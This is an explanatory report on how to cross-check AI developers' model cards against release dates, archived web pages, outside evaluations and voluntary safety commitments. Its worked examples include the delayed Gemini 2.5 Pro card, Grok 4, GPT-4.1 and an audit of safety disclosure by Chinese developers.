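# Cross-checking AI model cards against release dates, outside evaluations and public statements

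## Model cards, release dates and safety promises

A model card is a developer's description of an AI model, its intended uses and its test results. Cross-checking a card means comparing it with other public records, such as the launch announcement, outside testers' reports and the company's earlier promises, to find inconsistencies. Often no single record is enough to reveal a problem. In July 2023, Google pledged at the White House to publish a report with every major release that went beyond the state of the art. In late March 2025, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro and advertised it as a leader on common benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. On April 9, 2025, there was still no such report, as Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). The pledge and the launch announcement together show that a report was due, but a reader has to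 look for the report to find that it's missing.

### From two pages to three hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them researchers at Google, proposed that developers release each trained model with a "short (one to two page)" record called a model card. They had in mind cases like commercial face recognition, where researchers discovered only after companies had deployed the systems that error rates were much higher for darker-skinned women. So they wanted test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups.

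Mitchell and colleagues' template has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may change its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The first section matters most for cross-checking because it has fields for the model's date and version. They wanted the version there so that readers could match known bugs to the right model, but they didn't intend the section to force companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their two sample cards covered detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. Each detector had a single job, which is presumably why two pages seemed enough.

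The idea spread widely but unevenly. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) calls cards an industry norm and notes that Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, hosts over two million models, most of them with some documentation. But *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that over half of entries have incomplete documentation.

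The longer "system card" responded to a complaint that the original format covered only the model. A chatbot also has filters, instructions, connected tools and a user interface, and much of the risk arises there. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine and the system to the car. They credit researchers at Meta with formalising the idea. Promptfoo, a software vendor, thinks the first system card may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI then published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took up the practice.

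A document's name is a poor guide to its contents, though. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Meta's 22 system cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. A person or program that searches only for "system card" will report documents as missing when they exist under another title.

The change is most obvious in the cards' length. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and over 200 pages in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In between, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a joint card for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet at 122 pages, 36 of them on what Anthropic calls frontier risks. The contents list of Anthropic's *System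 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to page 316. OpenAI's cards are long too. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a comparison of 28 models, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words.

In a card of that size, a reader can easily miss details that change the meaning of the numbers. One is the checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot". In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so a checker has to look for the exceptions. Another is the configuration. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic chose which of the two to use for each test, so some scores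 in the card belong to a system that most readers can't use.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected the June 9 card on June 11 and June 25. OpenAI supplements its cards with separate addenda, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra instead of a separate card. A model's card may therefore be several files with different dates.

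A model card is very good evidence of what the developer claimed and when, but weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the developer usually chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, concludes that Anthropic overstated how far outsiders could verify the contents of its June 2026 card. Simula's researchers found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, so this looks like a weakness of model cards in general more than of one company.

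### The other public records

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes AI model documentation as scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts. Most of the records other than cards also come from the developer, and each is useful for proving something different.

Developers write launch posts and product pages to win users. These are the best source for the release date, and they show which results the company chose to advertise, but usually not how it got them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table of benchmark scores but refers readers to the system card for the method. The notes under the table are still worth reading. Fable scores are with safeguards on unless marked otherwise, and each company's scores on one cybersecurity benchmark come from a different set of tasks, so that row isn't really a comparison.

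Developers also keep version lists and changelogs for programmers who use a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. These can show that a version was available on a given date if its name is specific enough, but many names aren't. An alias is a general name that the provider points at whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only two of nine providers published a central list matching aliases to dated versions, although all nine had dated or otherwise versioned names. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 onward while replacing the model behind it several times. Even an exact version name doesn't provide a chain of custody, a publicly checkable link from a safety test to the model that users get. Abraham and Bucknall could not establish one for any of the nine providers.

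Outside evaluators' reports come from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and from research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. A report can show how the model performed in the evaluator's own set-up, but not how a different checkpoint would have performed. Many readers learn about this work through developers' summaries in model cards (the June 2026 card has sections on outside testing for cyber skills, alignment and AI research ability). The evaluator's own report, where there is one, is the better source to compare with the card.

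A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. The company sets thresholds, commits to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and states what it will do if so. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. A framework proves what a company had promised only as of a particular version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text while keeping the same web address or version label. Two people who downloaded the same framework a month apart could therefore have copies containing different promises.

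Press statements, the answers a spokesperson gives to a reporter, sometimes contain claims that the company makes nowhere else. For instance, Google DeepMind's spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that further documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". This is good evidence that the company made the claim, and of the day it did so, but no evidence that the claim is true. A word like "forthcoming" also sets no deadline that anyone could check.

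The other checks depend on archived web pages. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, stores dated copies of public pages. A copy shows what a page contained when the archive captured it, but usually not the day a change was made. Abraham and Bucknall used copies from one, three, six and twelve months before their scoring date. If a sentence appears in one copy but not the next, it was removed sometime between the two captures. The archive is also incomplete. Zhu got fourteen files from it but could not retrieve three other known versions from anywhere. For each file he retrieved, he recorded a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that others can confirm they have the identical text.

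### The White House and Seoul commitments

Many arguments about missing or late cards go back to two sets of voluntary promises. The Biden administration announced the first, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, on July 21, 2023. It was aimed at frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, as Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. They also agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release, according to the summary of the sixth commitment by SSTI, a US innovation-policy organisation. Those reports were to cover the safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the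 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how they implement those frameworks.

### Five kinds of discrepancy

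With these records side by side, the misfits that turn up fall into five kinds:

- A missing document. The model is out, and a report that the developer had promised, or that readers had good reason to expect, does not exist. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosed safety testing.
- A late document. The report exists, but the developer published it after the release. OpenAI put out the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, according to Nolan and Kahn.
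- A mismatched version. The developer tested one checkpoint and released another. OpenAI ran some of the evaluations of its o1 model on a "near-final" checkpoint, as a repost of the card's *Scope of testing* section shows.
- Conflicting results. Two sources give different findings for what looks like the same test. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has an example, where Anthropic had to correct its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to fit the latest version of Eleos's report.
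- Conduct that departs from a promise. The developer does something its policy seems to rule out, or skips something the policy seems to require. In The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the watchdog group argues that OpenAI's framework called for misalignment safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and that OpenAI evaded the rule.

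The kinds overlap. A missing document becomes a late one when the developer publishes it, and in either case the developer may also have broken a promise.

Sorting a mismatch into one of these categories doesn't settle how serious it is. To judge that, one has to check whether the records contradict each other. Two statements do so only if they can't both be true, which requires them to concern the same version of the model, the same measure under the same conditions, and the same point in time. Such contradictions seem fairly rare, and they can be mundane. In the first version of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the section on that subject. Taken as ratings on a scale, those conflict. Anthropic later changed the summary and described the change as a correction. A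 real contradiction can therefore have an innocent cause, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone lied.

Omitting information is different from stating something false. Google's spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been tested before its release, but Google had not published a model card. Both can be true, since a company can run tests without publishing the results. The spokesperson also did not say whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, but this does not mean that they had not. An omission counts against a developer only if it had a duty to disclose the information or had promised to, so the wording of its commitments matters.

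Dates or test conditions explain many other differences. AGORA collected its copy of the Seoul text in September 2024. The official page, UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations joined the list in an update of February 7, 2025. Some companies therefore appear on one list but not the other, and neither list is wrong. The o1 case is harder to settle. OpenAI explained in the card that the changes after the near-final checkpoint were incremental, on the same base model, and that it had judged its earlier frontier testing still applicable. That may well be right, but the explanation relies on the developer's own judgement.

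GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify than any of these because OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what OpenAI promised. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone over extended periods), which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks. It also conceded that the framework's wording is "ambiguous". The release is consistent with the framework under OpenAI's reading but not under the Midas Project's, and comparing the two documents won't show which reading is correct.

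## Comparing release dates with the dates of safety reports

Lateness is the easiest discrepancy to measure because it only requires subtracting one date from another. The disclosure lag is the number of days from a model's public release to the day its developer published its safety results. The lag is negative if the results came out before the release. If the developer hasn't published any results yet, the lag is at least the number of days since the release.

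A model's release date and its safety report's publication date can both be hard to determine. Developers often release a model in stages. OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" on June 26, 2026 and held back the wider release at the US government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. A system card published between those two stages would be late if measured from the first and early if measured from the second. A developer may also publish a short card first and the test results later, and the date on a document may not be the day it went online. For example, xAI (2025) put December 30 on the first page of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework but December 31 in the file name.

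A checker should therefore set a rule for each date before looking at any company. A sensible release date is the first day ordinary members of the public could use the model, whatever the developer called that stage, because any risks to the public begin then. The GPT-5.6 preview wouldn't count, since only selected partners had access. The matching publication date is the first day a public document gave a specific safety result for that model. A company's statement that it tested the model isn't enough. It also helps to record the date of the first card separately, because the first card and the first useful results can be weeks apart.

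### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two weeks after its launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no card. One came a week later. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a campaign group, has a dated timeline, and press reports fill in some details:

- March 25, 2025: Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to the public, with no information about safety testing.
- April 2: A Google DeepMind spokesperson first told Fortune that documentation was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn reported the following week.
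- April 3: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental".
- April 16: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which PauseAI calls essentially the same model, and published a first card.
- April 28: Google updated the card. The new version had 17 pages and included details of specific evaluations, according to TIME.
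- April to June: Google published further technical reports.

PauseAI was trying to show that Google had broken a promise, and TIME's article was about an open letter from PauseAI's British branch, so these two sources aren't fully independent. Fortune's reporting is a better check. Kahn and Nolan (2025) wrote on April 17, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that the card had come out three weeks after the model.

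The lag to the first card was 22 days. That card had only a brief section on safety tests, though, so for a reader who wants the results of specific evaluations the better figure is 34 days. Both numbers depend on taking March 25 as the release. Someone who thought that the real release was the April 16 preview would get much smaller ones:

| Release date chosen | Days to first card (April 16) | Days to specific evaluations (April 28) |
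|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" version, March 25 | 22 | 34 |
| "Preview" version, April 16 | 0 | 12 |

Google published the first card before it released the final version, so the card would even be early if measured from that final release.

The 12 days between the two versions of the card mattered because the second, dated April 28, added Google's conclusion that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had complained that the first card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google might not have finished its testing, or that it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users. The dates fit either explanation because they show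 when Google published the results but not when it obtained them.

### The "experimental" label

Doshi told TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the models, and publishes a card at the production launch. This has some logic, since a card for the experimental version could soon be out of date if the model changes a lot.

The word "limited" is hard to defend, because the model was publicly available by any ordinary standard. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had rolled it out to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME reported. The British parliamentarians who signed the open letter made the same objection.

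Her account also leaves it unclear why Google had to wait. She said that the company had already run safety tests, so it presumably could have published the results with a note that they applied to the experimental version. To its credit, Google then published the first card while it was still calling the model a "preview", before the production launch that Doshi had named as the right moment. A card therefore doesn't have to wait for a finished model.

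The label can still warn users to expect faults. But if a model counted as released only once the label came off, any developer could have a lag of zero by keeping the label on until its safety report was ready.

### Deep research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI's record in the same period was mixed. It released deep research, its tool for long research tasks, in February 2025, and TIME puts the lag before the safety report at 22 days. The article doesn't give the exact date of the launch or the report, so checking the figure requires OpenAI's launch post and the system card. Nolan and Kahn's "weeks after" is consistent with 22 days but too vague to confirm it. It is safer to treat the figure as approximate, especially since the TIME article puts the Seoul summit in February 2024, when it took place in May.

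Kahn and Nolan reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was not releasing a safety report for GPT-4.1 and did not plan to, so there is no lag to calculate. The company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini no later than the day after their release, so it was able to publish promptly.

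A checker should record GPT-4.1's safety report date as "none, by decision". Leaving out models without reports would distort any average, because a developer could then improve its score by withholding reports that would be late.

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and published one later. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, gives the release date as July 9, 2025. That fits Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), a July 10 news story about a demonstration the day before. The software developer Willison (2025) noted on July 10 that the model had no card. There was still none on July 17, so the lag was at least 8 days. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, suggested that xAI had skipped the step entirely. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing. According to Fortune, he wrote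 on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but did not give the results.

On August 29, TIME wrote that xAI had not yet released a safety report for Grok 4. This was very probably wrong. The first page of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", nine days before TIME's article. The card also contains what a safety report should, with scores for refusing harmful requests, deception, and knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.

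The date on the card is weak evidence on its own, because xAI wrote it and could have put the file online later. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post critical of xAI's safety policy, reports that xAI removed a passage from the card on August 21 or 22, so the card must already have been public. The lag was therefore about 42 days, and no more than 44. A dated archive copy from before August 29 would show that the card was public by then, without relying on xAI or one of its critics. TIME may have been repeating Fortune's July coverage, which was correct when it was published. Any claim that a document doesn't exist should include the date when someone last looked for it.

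A card that comes six weeks late may also describe a different system from the one released. In August, xAI reported tests of the versions "now available to our customers". By then, it had added a refusal policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. xAI credited this policy with greatly reducing harmful answers. AI Lab Watch claims that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at its launch in July. If that's right, the near-zero rates of harmful answers in the card don't apply to the system that people used in the first weeks.

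### An audit of 857 Chinese releases

These cases became known because reporters noticed them, so they can't show how common late reports are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, tried to count systematically in 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, or 3.6%. The results were available at or before launch for only nine models, or 1.1% of the total.

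Nine releases had a disclosure lag of zero or less. Another 22 had results, but SemiAnalysis did not find them available by launch. The remaining 826 had no results, so their lag is undefined. Because these are far more than half of the releases, there is no median lag to report, and an average over the 31 with results would describe only a small minority. The share of releases with results by launch day is a better summary of the whole group.

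The low percentages depend partly on the counting rules, which Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes in the most detail. SemiAnalysis included 741 product models and 116 research models. For each, it recorded the date of first public appearance, the licence, and whether the developer had released the weights. It then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. To count, a document had to contain a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful outputs, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements about safe training or evaluation did not count, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions.

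The rule against general statements excludes DeepSeek's public description of its safety evaluations and adversarial tests, because it is a policy and not a result for any one release. When DeepSeek released V3.2, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had tested the model for safety, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer thinks V3.2 is probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but it worries about later models, because a developer can't take back an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If such a model is dangerous, a safety result published a month after release comes too late to stop it from spreading.

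The rule about sizes is more debatable. Suppose a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest. SemiAnalysis would count one release in eight as covered, while a competitor with the same test and a single size would score 100%. The rule is defensible, since a result for one model may not hold for another. But it makes the percentage depend on how finely a company divides its products, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking for this reason. Some American practice would also score poorly under the rule. Google's spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the company would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so the audit can't show whether there is a gap between the two countries or how large it is.

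The audit gives a single total for a period that starts in 2021, before system cards were an established practice, so it can't show whether disclosure has recently improved. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 besides the 31 already mentioned. These 13 probably had some safety information that was too general to count. Baptista emphasises in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, a report for Reuters, that the audit measured publication and not whether the companies had tested their models in private.

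SemiAnalysis also concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts model sizes. It is stronger evidence of a gap in disclosure than the 3.6% because it concerns the most capable models and the most serious risks.

### Releases in 2026

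xAI seems to have stopped skipping model cards since Grok 4. It published the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September 2025 and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated April 7, 2026. xAI claims on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models.

It is harder to establish whether the cards arrive on time. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that the model was already publicly available through its apps. The card therefore came out on the day of release at the earliest, but xAI did not give the release date there, so a checker has to find it elsewhere before calculating any delay. The file names have also become less useful. The Grok 4 card's file name included the date, but those of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* have short codes instead. Two versions of the Grok 4.5 card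 are posted at separate addresses, and neither file name shows which is older.

The wider evidence is more about companies' safety policies than about whether they publish model cards on time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. But a better framework doesn't mean that a company will publish its next model card on time.

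Staged releases also make it harder to compare 2026 with 2025. A developer that gives partners several weeks of early access can use that time to finish its card before the public launch. Its lag may then fall to zero even if it writes up its tests no faster than before. For GPT-5.6, it would therefore help to record both June 26 and the public release date, and to report separately how long partners waited for the results.

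### Files replaced at the same address

The calculations so far assume that a checker can tell when each result appeared. This is difficult when a developer replaces a file but keeps its web address, as Google did with the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Someone who opened the card in May 2025 would have found the detailed evaluations. If they then read in the press that Google had published the card on April 16, they could have concluded that the evaluations took 22 days to appear instead of 34. They couldn't discover the mistake from the current file, because the version without those results is no longer at that address.

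Archived copies can show which version of a model card was online at a given time. PauseAI links to two Internet Archive copies of the Google file, one for each version of the card. The archive saved the first at 04:41 UTC on April 17 and the second at 19:00 UTC on May 2. The first time was still the evening of April 16 in California, so the copy is consistent with the reported publication date. The measured lag between a release and its report can therefore change by a day depending on the time zone used.

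The general method has three steps:

1. Collect all the archived copies of the address and put them in order of capture.
2. Find the last copy that lacks the safety result and the first copy that contains it.
3. Subtract the release date from both capture dates. The true lag lies between the two answers.

The two copies show that the detailed Gemini evaluations appeared between 23 and 38 days after release, which rules out the 22 days that a reader of the current file might assume. Reports that Google updated the card on April 28 narrow the range to 34 days. Archived copies from the days in between could narrow it without relying on those reports. A copy could also resolve smaller disagreements. Kahn and Nolan described the first card as six pages long, while TIME described it as eight, so either one of them miscounted or they were looking at different versions.

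The method works less well for a new file. The first archived copy then gives only the latest possible publication date, since the file may have been online for days before the archive captured it. Establishing the earliest possible date requires other evidence, such as an archived index page that doesn't list the card, or a person who looked for it and found nothing. For Grok 4, Willison and Nolan provided that evidence in July.

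The date inside a document can't replace these checks, because the text can change while the date stays the same. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI cut the passage from its Grok 4 card in August 2025 without announcing the change or updating the line "Last updated: August 20". The deleted text included a paragraph about tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Two different documents now have the same title and date, so "the August 20 card" could mean either. The edit doesn't affect the disclosure lag, because both versions contain test results, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the institute found. AI Lab Watch quoted the deleted paragraph, but an archived copy of the original file would be better evidence. A checker who saves each file and its hash on the day of reading doesn't have to rely on an archive having captured it in time.

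## Comparing a developer's conduct with its promises and legal duties

A three-week wait for a model card breaks a promise only if the developer had promised the card sooner. Checking this means establishing who the promise binds, what they must do, by when, and with what exceptions. These details should come from the promise's original wording, because press summaries and campaign material often leave out the qualifications.

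The White House commitments of 2023 show how much it can matter which models a promise covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The September wording would therefore cover a company's new best model even if it was weaker than GPT-4, but the July wording would not.

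### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29, 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's chief executive. The letter's web page now lists 63 names, presumably because others signed later. The signatories are MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The signatures are good evidence of political support, but not of 60 separate investigations.

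The signatories demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests. The first two demands would fill gaps in the Seoul text, which does not define deployment or set a deadline for safety reports. These gaps suggest that a breach would be hard to prove from the wording alone.

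Google denied the accusation. Its spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), checked its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March 25 release. The two statements are compatible because the spokesperson didn't say when the testing took place. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the spokesperson without the admission about timing, so someone who read only that article could easily have assumed that AISI tested the model before its release.

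### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Four parts of the Seoul text bear on the dispute. In AGORA's copy, they come to this:

| Clause | What the companies promised | Deadline | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | To report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | None | One item in a list of "current best practices" |
| I | To assess the risks of their models and consider outside evaluations | Risk assessment must include the period before deployment | Outside evaluations only "as appropriate" |
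| VII | To be publicly transparent about how they carry out I to VI | None | Does not apply where disclosure would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing risks | None | None |

Google signed the commitments, so they bind it, but only as a voluntary promise. They apply only to frontier models, defined in the text as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly qualifies if Google's launch claims were true. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" mattered because, if it was right, none of these clauses applied to GPT-4.1.

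TIME and Nolan both wrote that the companies had pledged to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. In the preamble, those two words apply to capabilities, limitations and uses, but not to risk assessments. Google publicised the model's capabilities on the day of release, and the preamble sets no deadline for the rest and doesn't mention model cards. One could reply that a list of limitations is most useful when people start using a model, or that publishing on release day was already best practice in 2025. Both arguments are reasonable, but they rely more on the pledge's purpose than on its wording.

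**Commitment I.** In its briefing, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this commitment, because the first safety report came almost a month after release and left out external testing. PauseAI is right to be cautious, since Commitment I is about assessing risks, and a company can assess them without publishing anything. Google said that it had tested the model before release, and PauseAI has no evidence that it hadn't.

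Google's admission to TIME is better evidence on this point than anything in the briefing. If AISI did not have the model before release, Google could not have considered AISI's results when it decided to release it. This doesn't establish a breach, though, because under the text, companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers, and TIME does not report when they got access. The clause also mentions evaluations by a company's home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google, that is the United States, so AISI would count as another kind of outside evaluator.

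**Commitment VII** best fits a complaint about a late safety report, since it is where the companies promised to be open about their risk assessments. PauseAI's briefing doesn't cite it. The open letter quotes the words "public transparency" but leaves out the exception that follows them. Google might have used that exception to withhold, for example, test results that would help an attacker. It is harder to see how the exception could cover whether a government institute had tested the model, which Google disclosed to TIME in August, apparently without difficulty. But this commitment has no deadline either, so a checker can report how long Google took but can't show from the text that it took too long.

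PauseAI alleges an explicit breach of Commitment VIII because Google did not state whether governments had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked. This is its strongest charge. Commitment VIII has no exception for sensitive information, and the words "if at all" mean that a company with no outside testers can comply by saying so. According to PauseAI, none of the reports Google published up to June named the outside testers or stated whether governments were among them. Google answered the question about AISI through a journalist in August, five months after release.

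Whether this was a breach depends on how one reads the clause. It could require an explanation for each model, which would fit its purpose, since a general statement about outside testing wouldn't tell anyone what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Or it could require only a description of the company's general process. PauseAI's quotation stops before the words that best support this second reading, which say that companies must also explain how outsiders help to judge whether the company's safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. A company normally has one framework for all its frontier models, so a single standing explanation might be enough. On that reading, a checker would have to look for such an explanation in Google's framework and on its safety pages before alleging a breach.

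The per-model reading seems more plausible, but the wording doesn't settle this, so "explicit" is too strong. It would be more accurate to say that Google went five months without publicly stating whether a government body had tested the model, and that this broke commitment VIII if the commitment applies to each model separately.

### Why Google?

One objection is that other companies disclosed less. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, and Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies, but had chosen Google because DeepMind's London headquarters were nearby.

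That is a sensible way for a British campaign group to pick a target, but the letter therefore can't show that Google was worse than its rivals. The rivals' failures don't excuse Google either, since each company made the promise for itself. Their conduct is relevant only to the preamble, because what other developers do is evidence of "current best practices". Meta's thin model card helps Google's case, while OpenAI's same-day safety reports for GPT-5 and other launches hurt it, although GPT-5 came out months after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

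### Scoring sixteen companies by the same rules

A fairer comparison would judge every company by the same questions. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight White House commitments, splitting them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For example, the promise of public reporting became seven indicators, including whether the company reported its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

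They then scored all 16 signatories using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Their scores matched for 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. Because two careful readers with the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a single checker's verdict on a promise like commitment VIII deserves some caution.

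OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers attribute the capability reporting to companies' commercial interest in advertising what their models can do.

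The researchers gave a score of 0 whenever they could not find enough public documentation, so a company that had broken a promise got the same score as one that had kept it without publishing evidence. They acknowledge this, and also that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A 0 for reporting safety evaluations is therefore fairly good evidence of a broken promise, provided that the company had a model within the commitment's scope, but a 0 for protecting model weights is much weaker evidence, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its security.

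The researchers also had to score commitments that didn't apply to a company. Anthropic made no models that produce audio or images, so it got full marks for watermarking such content. But some companies that mostly don't develop models got 0 for protecting model weights. An inapplicable promise could therefore raise one company's score and lower another's, which makes the overall percentages less reliable than the individual scores. The researchers published their justifications for the individual scores, so readers can check them.

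The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. It is 0% in the text and 100% in a figure, and changing it from 0% to 100% raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9%.

The scores also don't measure whether reports come out on time. None of the seven indicators for public reporting mentions a date, so a company could publish its report weeks late and still get every point. Google got six of the seven at the end of 2024, less than three months before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

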